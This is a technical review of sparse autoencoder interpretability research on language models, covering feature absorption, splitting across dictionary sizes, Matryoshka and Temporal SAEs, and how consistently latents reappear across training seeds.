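In the TopK SAEs, the letter latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other latents scored higher. At k = 20, its score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. The scores before the TopK step may therefore reveal a property that the list of active latents omits.

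Many gaps have a cause other than absorption. The latents for B and M often failed to activate on Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-" and "me-", but absorption by other latents explains only 7 of these 327 misses. The model represents the first letter of these words weakly. The study used isolated tokens and hand-set thresholds, so its percentages may not apply to concepts that depend on context.

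### Parts of speech

Grammar is a useful test of higher levels because linguists have already labelled the categories. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used a corpus of about 252,000 English tokens labelled with 17 parts of speech, such as noun, verb and punctuation. They ran it through Llama 3 8B and an SAE with 131,072 latents on layer 30.

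For each category, they trained a linear classifier to separate its words from all others and ranked the latents by their weight in the classifier. They then kept the fewest top-ranked latents needed for 95 per cent of the category's words to activate at least one. This gave 498 latents across all 17 categories. A classifier that used only these latents classified about 88 per cent of words correctly, and replacing half of them with random latents reduced this to 69 per cent.

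No category corresponded to a single latent. Determiners such as "the" came closest, with one dominant latent, while adjectives had no dominant latent. The group for prepositions had 16 latents and the group for nouns had 34. The groups also overlapped. On average, a noun in held-out text activated at least one latent in the noun group and in nearly two of the 16 other groups. Some of this overlap comes from words that can be a verb or a noun, such as "drink", because latents for verbs are also active on the noun.

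As a control, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random category and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 54 per cent, from which they conclude that memorising words plays a minor role. This is doubtful, because a classifier they trained on the model's input embeddings, which contain no information about context, was also right 88 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that the latents contain enough information to identify most parts of speech, but not that they represent grammar separately from the words. The researchers attribute the small groups for categories such as determiners mainly to those categories having few word forms.

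A concept can also lie in the overlap between two latents. Zhang and colleagues found one latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs of sorting and arranging. The two were active together only on verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Of the 120 pairs of latents they examined that were often active together, 37 had an overlap that a simple rule described well.

### How the mix changes with depth

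The usual view is that early layers represent words and later ones represent ideas. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar progression in an image model, from colours and textures through objects to whole scenes. In language models, the last layers must also help predict the next token. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed.

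*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found the same shift in Gemma 3 4B. Few latents were linked to the upcoming noun before about layer 15. The number reached about 1,500 at layer 17 and 3,500 at layer 24, then stayed constant.

Latents in the middle layers had low input and output scores, so neither the tokens that activate them nor the tokens they promote describe them well. This may explain a result in *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe latents. Its descriptions of latents in Gemma 2 9B were best at 30 per cent of the model's depth and noticeably worse at 50 per cent.

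A latent's depth is still a poor substitute for testing its level. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses an SAE that selects a layer for each token. For token-level and syntactic latents, 40 per cent of the selected layers were in the deepest of three bands and only 26 per cent in the shallowest, although this category also included noise. The number of latents in the part-of-speech groups also changed little with depth, from 530 in layer 2 to 501 in layer 15 and 498 in layer 30.

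### Training an SAE to find topics

Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs learn so many local, token-specific latents because standard training treats every token as a separate example. The topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next while grammar and word choice change, but the training loss does not use this difference.

Their Temporal SAE reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for general latents. These must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the remaining 80 per cent then help to reconstruct what is left. An extra loss applies only to the general latents. In slightly simplified form, for each token in a batch, it is

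loss = −ln [exp s(z_t, z_{t−1}) / Σ exp s(z_t, z′)]

Here z_t is the list of general latent activations for the token, z_{t−1} is the list for the preceding token, and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over the preceding tokens of all examples in the batch. The loss is small when a token's general latents resemble those of the preceding token more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the SAE could reduce the loss by making the general latents the same everywhere.

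On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 76 per cent for BatchTopK, and both had an average interpretation score of 0.83. Small sets of the Temporal SAE's latents were better at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, and as good or slightly worse at identifying parts of speech. When the researchers joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the most active latents changed at the boundaries between passages. One latent that became active on the Gita was labelled "Worship and spiritual practices".

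The subject test is the best evidence here because training used no subject labels, whereas identifying the question is close to what the loss directly rewards. The results support the claim that activations contain topic information that standard SAEs leave scattered. They do not show that the local latents are mistakes, since a model also needs local information to predict the next token.

Improving accuracy at one level can reduce it at another. In a smaller model, comparing each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour raised accuracy at identifying the question by 11 percentage points but lowered accuracy at identifying parts of speech by 10 points. Some topic latents also stayed active after the text moved to an unrelated passage, so an active topic latent may describe earlier text.

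### Active latents as a list of properties

If the latents active on a word were a list of the thing's properties, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add latents and remove none, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns, adding up to five compatible adjectives to each. They compared the latents active on the noun itself in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel".

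Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth. A TopK SAE has to drop some latents when it adds others, but the effect also appeared in SAEs without a fixed limit on active latents. However, in artificial data built from known directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original latents.

One possible explanation is absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" replaces the one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues think this explains only part of the loss, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar trends. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used some of that information. Of these, around 80 per cent had scores near zero on the noun, not strongly negative ones. The count also gives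 a barely active latent the same weight as a strong one, so some losses may be small changes around a threshold.

Some of the lost latents may not have represented shovels. For example, a latent for a noun directly after "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The researchers did not sort the lost latents by level, so it is unclear how many represented properties of the object.

A latent's failure to activate is weak evidence that a thing lacks a property, and the number of latents two things share is a poor measure of their similarity. When Bolik and colleagues used the number of shared latents to rank how typical different animals or objects are of their category, the rankings barely correlated with human judgements. Anyone who wants to use a latent to detect shovels should therefore test it on "yellow shovel", "old shovel" and "broken yellow shovel" as well as "shovel".

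## Whether a concept survives a change of dictionary size

A latent that detects shovels in a dictionary of 16,000 latents may have no counterpart in one of 65,000, even if both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model. Researchers choose the dictionary size, often to fit their budget, so a latent that exists at only one size may reflect that choice more than the model.

### One concept at several sizes

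*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) followed one concept through dictionaries of increasing size, using a small language model trained on simple children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was active on words for girls and women, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". The dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a latent for female words, but it did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents.

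In feature absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears and several narrower ones replace it. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

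Sparsity encourages splitting for the same reason it encourages absorption, because one active latent is sparser than two. An SAE with enough latents can have separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, each with a decoder direction that also encodes "punctuation mark". The SAE still represents that a token is punctuation, but no single latent is active on all punctuation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a condition for avoiding this. Training keeps concepts in separate latents if switching one concept off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Commas and punctuation don't meet this condition, because a token that is not punctuation can't be a comma.

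The latents that a concept splits into may not mean anything individually. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a binary property, concerning the position of names in a sentence, that was spread over at least ten latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 small. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

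A larger dictionary could divide up what a smaller one already represents, or it could add information the smaller one lacks. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The paper uses a method called SAE stitching, which copies a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now adds it twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent.

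Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, but cosine similarity can help predict which latents from the larger SAE will reduce the error when added to the smaller one. In GPT-2, latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

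The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is inactive, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. In total, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller SAE, and adding all of them to it cut its error by almost 10 per cent. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94 per cent of latents had a match with a similarity above 0.7, so differences in random seed probably explain few of the 657 unmatched latents.

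For reconstruction latents, the researchers replaced the related latents in the smaller SAE with the larger SAE's versions. This almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some inserted latents were narrower versions of a single old one, as in feature splitting, but others resembled several at once. For example, an SAE with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while an SAE with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours latents for combinations even when colour and shape are independent.

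### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain latents that combine several concepts, it should be possible to break those latents down. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each original latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

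The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. To check the meta-latents' meanings, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the four wrong options were random, so the model rarely had to distinguish between similar latents, such as Einstein and another physicist. The meta-latents' resemblance to the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size is more informative. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

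"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members cannot be divided further. Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs show that many latents in large ones are not atomic. The paper concludes that no single dictionary size gives the right list of units, and recommends trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task.

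The case against completeness is strong because it rests on measured reconstruction error, but the case against atomicity is weaker. Nearly half of the variance in the decoder directions remains unexplained, and a model could represent Einstein as a unit even if his direction partly overlaps with those for scientists and Germany. The experiments also varied only the dictionary size. From the smallest GPT-2 dictionary to the largest, the number of latents grew 128-fold, while the average number active on a token rose only from 35 to 44. Latents might therefore combine concepts because too few of them can be active at once.

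### A theory of atoms

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg defend a version of that explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a model's representation of a text x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each a is the fixed direction of one concept, an atom, and each z is how strongly that concept is present. At most K of the M atoms are active on any text, and the directions differ enough for the activations to be worked out from the sum. If the texts also cover every combination of atoms richly enough, the list of atoms is unique in a strong sense. Any smaller dictionary that describes the representations exactly must, on some texts, use at least twice as many active units.

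Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than there are atoms, and reconstruct only approximately. The authors' main theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let p_i be the share of texts on which atom i is active. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m), where T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + …

Here C is a constant and T(m) is the combined frequency of the atoms beyond the m most common. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so rarer atoms pass the test and the common ones still pass. The theorem also assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active latents, that training comes close to the best possible loss, and that for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. If two concepts always occurred together, no SAE could separate them. Another theorem covers parent and child concepts, such as "pet"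 and "dog", where the child never occurs without the parent.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of rank and C is 1, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is certain to recover only about the 64 most common atoms. In the authors' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share. The theorems have computer-checked proofs, so the open question is whether real models satisfy the assumptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg derive three predictions:

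- Many latents in a small dictionary have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share the concepts that are common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries contain both parents and children, so a parent that disappears through splitting should return.

### Testing the predictions

The researchers tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million texts, using nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. Two latents counted as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one match.

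In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the latents for Gemini and 69 per cent of those for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching by activity instead of direction lowered these figures to 60 and 66 per cent. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, frequent latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who asked how much of a larger dictionary is new, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg asked how much of a smaller one survives. If a dictionary doubles in size and every old latent survives, half of the latents in the larger dictionary still have no counterpart in the smaller one.

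To test the prediction about training data, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents had matches, depending on which two mixtures were compared. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. One mixture contained all the data in the other four, so some pairs were far from independent.

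To test the prediction about parents and children, the researchers looked for latents that matched known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the groups in a taxonomy of species. At every level, the average match was best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072. Words that begin with "a" provide an example of a parent that vanishes and returns. The table shows the share of words with each beginning on which the broadest "a" latent in the Gemini dictionaries was active:

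| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With a dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents were active instead of the general one on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 131,072 latents, those beginnings still had their own latents, but the general latent was also active on them.

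One explanation is that a latent can combine several atoms, like a molecule. Suppose that "pet", "dog" and "cat" have perpendicular directions p, d and c of length one, and that texts about pets are represented equally often by p + d and p + c. An SAE with one latent for these texts does best with a direction proportional to 2p + d + c, which is active on every pet text but misses a quarter of each vector's squared length. With two latents, it can use p + d and p + c and reconstruct everything exactly, but no latent stands for pets in general.

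A third latent improves the reconstruction only if the strengths vary. On a text with the vector 0.5p + d, the latent for p + d leaves out 10 per cent of the squared length, while separate latents for "pet" and "dog" reconstruct the vector exactly. Both of these latents must be active at once, so the SAE needs a large enough k. In the experiment, the "a" latent no longer disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest. The return of the parent in the table may therefore be due as much to the higher k as to the extra latents.

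This plausibly reconciles the theory with the meta-SAE results, since Leask and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries while barely changing the number of active latents. In the Gemini dictionaries, the typical cosine similarity between latents for different "a" beginnings fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, as expected if the shared part had moved into its own latent. But the latents of the largest dictionary are used as stand-ins for atoms, and they may themselves be divisible. Training a meta-SAE on that dictionary would test this directly.

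### Seeds and token-level models

A latent can also fail to find a match because the larger dictionary started from a different seed. For three sizes, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained a second Gemini SAE that differed only in its seed:

| Dictionary size | Matched in the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% (eight dictionaries) |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% (five) |
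| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% (two) |

At a dictionary size of 32,768, changing the seed removed almost as many matches as changing the size, so most of the failures there are little evidence about splitting. At 512, nearly all latents reappeared with a new seed, but four in ten were missing from at least one larger dictionary, so size clearly mattered.

The same percentages probably do not apply to SAEs trained on a language model's token-by-token activations. Embedding models are used mostly for search, so they have little need to encode commas or the first letter of the next word. A language model's activations contain a great deal of this local information, along with dense signals such as position. Testing SAEs on these activations is the paper's stated next step.

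The token-level evidence is mixed. The 94 per cent agreement between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size is as high as any in the embedding models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement on Gemma 2 2B. It compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs of the same size and design trained on 500 million. As the smaller training set grew from 5 to 50 million tokens, the share of latents with a match rose from 2 to 29 per cent in BatchTopK SAEs and from 28 to 47 per cent in ReLU SAEs. The matching rule was stricter, requiring encoder rows to match as well as decoder directions, and the SAEs had seen very different amounts of data. These figures therefore can't refute the atomic theory, but they are a good reason not to expect 70 per cent of latents to persist in a token-level dictionary. The finding that common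 concepts persist better than rare ones is more likely to hold at the token level, because Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents fire more often.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Instead of hoping that parents return at a larger size, Bussmann and colleagues changed the training loss to keep them. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. For Gemma 2 2B, the nested dictionaries consisted of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. Leaving out a small term that prevents dead latents, the loss is

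L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The first 2,048 latents must do as well as they can without help, so they tend to learn broad concepts. A gap in one of them is costly. If the latent for female words were silent on "Lily", a later latent for "Lily" could repair the full reconstruction but not the smaller ones. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and a latent for female names without those gaps.

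On Gemma, with 40 active latents per token, the researchers compared it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

Automatic interpretation scores were about equal. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions and 55 per cent in the BatchTopK ones, so the Matryoshka latents shared less information with one another. Training took about 50 per cent longer with five nested dictionaries. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller increase of about 25 per cent per step for a TopK version.

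A less obvious drawback is that the inner dictionaries are small, and small dictionaries mix concepts. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two artificial concepts, a parent and a child that occurred only together with the parent. The latent pointed mainly towards the parent but included about a quarter as much of the child. The researchers call this mixing hedging, and it lowers the reconstruction error when the child has no latent of its own. In real language models, hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and had not disappeared at 65,536.

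Hedging and absorption push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, so the researchers tried to balance them by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. With five levels, the best compromise was to multiply the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards, so the smallest dictionary had about a third of the weight of the largest. The resulting SAE beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on several tests, but not all.

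Matryoshka training addresses only the loss of broad concepts within one dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that this training does not guarantee that the same latents recur in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### Checking one latent at two other sizes

To check a single latent, a researcher needs one smaller and one larger dictionary for the same layer, preferably trained on the same data. A higher k is better for the larger dictionary, because with the same k it is more likely to lack the broader parent latents. The researcher finds the decoder direction closest to the latent's in each dictionary and compares when the latents are active on the same held-out text.

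The second step is necessary because moderately similar latents can respond to unrelated things. Ghosh and colleagues show a pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 in which one latent responds to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. High similarity can also mislead, because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction. A latent for female words could therefore match almost perfectly and still fail to activate on "Lily".

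If the latent has a match in both dictionaries, and the latent and its two matches are active on mostly the same tokens, its concept does not depend on the choice of dictionary size. This is the best result for someone who wants a broad, reusable latent.

If a concept has a matching latent only in the larger dictionary, it was probably too rare to get its own latent in the smaller one, as with "make sure", and the latent is still a good candidate. If the match is only in the smaller dictionary, the researcher should look for several latents in the larger one that together cover the same tokens. Finding them shows that the concept has split, and the choice between the original latent and its parts depends on whether the task needs a general concept such as "punctuation" or a specific one such as "comma".

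If neither dictionary has a match, the latent may represent a combination, such as "blue square", that gets its own latent only at this dictionary size. It may also be an artifact of the random seed. In the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents, 45 per cent had no match even in another dictionary of the same size, so the researcher needs a second run at the original size to distinguish between these explanations.

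## Measuring whether latents reappear in another training run

To find out which latents depend on the random seed, a researcher trains the same SAE again and looks for each latent in the new dictionary. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train two or more SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Scale every decoder direction to length one.
3. For each latent in one run, find a counterpart in the other. The numbering is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run normally has nothing to do with latent 500 in the other.
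4. Count the pair as a match if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

Published results range from almost no latents recurring to more than 80 per cent, partly because researchers carry out these steps in different ways.

### What a cosine similarity of 0.7 means

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. At that angle, the component of one direction along the other contains 0.7², or 49 per cent, of its squared length. A match at 0.7 therefore shows that two latents are related, but not that they are the same. For comparison, among 16,384 random directions in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small's activations, the closest to a given latent would typically have a similarity of about 0.14.

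A latent could also match one latent in each of two other runs even though those two have nothing in common. If both lie 46 degrees from it, on opposite sides, they are about 90 degrees apart.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether latents with similar directions have similar meanings. They paired the latents of two TopK SAEs, had a language model describe both latents in each pair, and had a model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, those between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1, and the least similar pairs scored 1.7. This supports a cosine threshold somewhere above 0.5, but it can't show that 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.8, because the top group covers everything from 0.58 to 1 and each average comes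 from only 20 pairs.

When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of recurring latents fell for every SAE design they tested, but the designs' ranking stayed the same. Rankings are therefore safer than percentages to compare across thresholds.

### Nearest match or one-to-one match

The simplest rule takes the most similar latent in the other run, even if another latent has already claimed it. The alternative is a one-to-one pairing, which researchers compute with the Hungarian algorithm. It finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example with two latents in each run:

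| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Latent A2 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

By nearest match, A1 and A2 both match B1, so all of run A's latents recur in run B. Starting from run B, only B1 has a match. One-to-one pairing maximizes total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 1.10, rather than A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.05. A2 then has no match, because its similarity to B2 is only 0.20. If A1 responds to "calm", A2 to "peaceful" and B1 to both, it is defensible to say either that A2 recurs or that it doesn't, since its concept survives in run B but not as a separate latent.

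Nearest matching and one-to-one matching give nearly the same results in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues applied both rules to the same SAEs, and the two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard similarity of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer one-to-one matching in principle but also found that both rules matched essentially the same share of latents. Nearest matching works for a single latent or for dictionaries of different sizes, and it takes much less compute. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to pair two dictionaries of 65,536 latents one-to-one.

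Song and colleagues use the absolute value of the cosine, so a pair at −0.9 counts as much as a pair at 0.9. This suits dictionaries whose coefficients can be negative. In an SAE, however, two latents with opposite decoder directions change the reconstruction in opposite ways, so someone selecting individual latents should keep the sign.

### Encoder, decoder or activity

Two latents with similar decoder directions may still be active on different tokens if their encoder rows differ. Paulo and Belrose therefore pair the latents from the two runs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder row. They call a latent shared only if it has the same counterpart in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7.

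Ghosh and colleagues applied this rule in their October 2026 study of training data and reported its parts separately. For their BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the counterpart for 83 per cent of latents, but only 29 per cent passed the whole rule. So a statement that latents "have a counterpart" in another run can mean only that the two pairings agreed.

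*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents for which this similarity is above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's rule. Reporting all three is good practice because readers can then compare the results with those of most other studies.

The other option is to run both SAEs on the same text and compare when their latents fire. This directly tests what a user of the latent cares about, but it needs enough text for rare latents to fire many times, while comparing weights needs none. When the language model has changed, comparing activity may be the only option. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that, among nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, an SAE from one copy failed badly on the activations of another. The paper's explanation is that the copies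 compute the same things in coordinates that differ by a random rotation, which would make decoder directions from two copies look unrelated even where the latents have the same function.

### An average score for two dictionaries

Song and colleagues summarise the agreement between two runs in one number, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC = (1/F) · max over π of Σ |cos(d_i, d′_π(i))|

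Here F is the dictionary size, d_i is the decoder direction of latent i in the first run, and π is a one-to-one pairing that matches latent i to latent π(i) in the second run. The score is the average similarity under the best pairing. With more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs of runs.

PW-MCC is an average similarity with no threshold, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of latents recur. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. The score would be about the same if a third of the pairs were identical and the rest lay just below 0.7, but only a third would pass. The distribution of similarities matters more than the average. For the TopK SAE of Song and colleagues, the distribution is reassuring, since 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58.

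An average also needs a baseline, because even the nearest of many random directions has a similarity above zero. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* studied a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest counterpart levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random-dictionary baseline of about 0.30. That baseline is twice the figure calculated above for GPT-2, because random directions are closer together in spaces with fewer dimensions.

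### The probability that one latent reappears

To select latents, a researcher needs a number for each latent, which an average over the dictionary can't provide. Gerasimov and colleagues train N + 1 SAEs, choose one as the anchor, and compute for each of its latents

p̂_i = (number of the other N runs with a latent whose similarity to latent i is at least 0.7) / N

The fraction of the N other runs that contain a match for a latent, p̂, estimates the latent's reappearance probability, which is the chance that a new training run would contain a similar latent. The paper calls a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In the main experiment N is 95, so a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of the other runs and an unstable one in at most four.

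Few other studies can afford 96 runs. With three, each latent has only two comparisons, and p̂ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose that the true probability is 0.8, which is well below the cut-off for a stable latent. Both of the other runs will contain a match 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, and the latent will look perfectly stable. The table shows how often a latent would pass as stable, assuming that the runs are independent:

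| True reappearance probability | Match in both of 2 runs | Match in all of 4 runs | Match in at least 91 of 95 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 41% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 66% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | Over 99% |

Similarly, a latent with a true match probability of 0.2 has no match in either of two runs 64 per cent of the time. Ninety-five comparisons are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.95, but not to classify latents whose probability is very close to the cut-off.

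Label noise of this kind affects any study that tries to predict stability. When Lim and colleagues labelled latents from five seeds instead of three, the AUC of one of their predictors rose from 0.812 to 0.857, as expected if the extra runs corrected some labels. For a whole dictionary, the noise mostly averages out over thousands of latents, and Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a steady PW-MCC. Three runs are therefore adequate for comparing SAE designs, but they sort individual latents only roughly.

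### How many latents recur

The best-known figure comes from Paulo and Belrose, who trained two TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents each on the output of a feedforward layer in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared. The share was 42 per cent for a dictionary of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of a match, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 per cent, would have no match in all eight. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The pairwise share of 42 per cent is an average over some latents that nearly always recur and others that hardly ever do.

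Gerasimov and colleagues saw this split directly in TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, k = 64 and a billion tokens. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. This can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent because it is the chance that a random latent has a match in one other run. Likely reasons for the gap are that Paulo and Belrose used a stricter encoder-and-decoder rule, a dictionary twice as large, and SAEs trained on a different part of a different model.

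The researchers also compared five SAE designs on the same layer at the same dictionary size:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
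| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k. Differences of a few percentage points deserve little weight, because elsewhere the paper reports different figures, 8.0 per cent of latents unstable and 44.7 per cent stable, for what appears to be the same TopK setting with k = 64.

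Allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes a TopK dictionary less repeatable. Lim and colleagues also found this on Pythia-70m, where about 64 per cent of latents were stable at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. The model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents can probably build the same vector in many ways, and different runs learn different ones.

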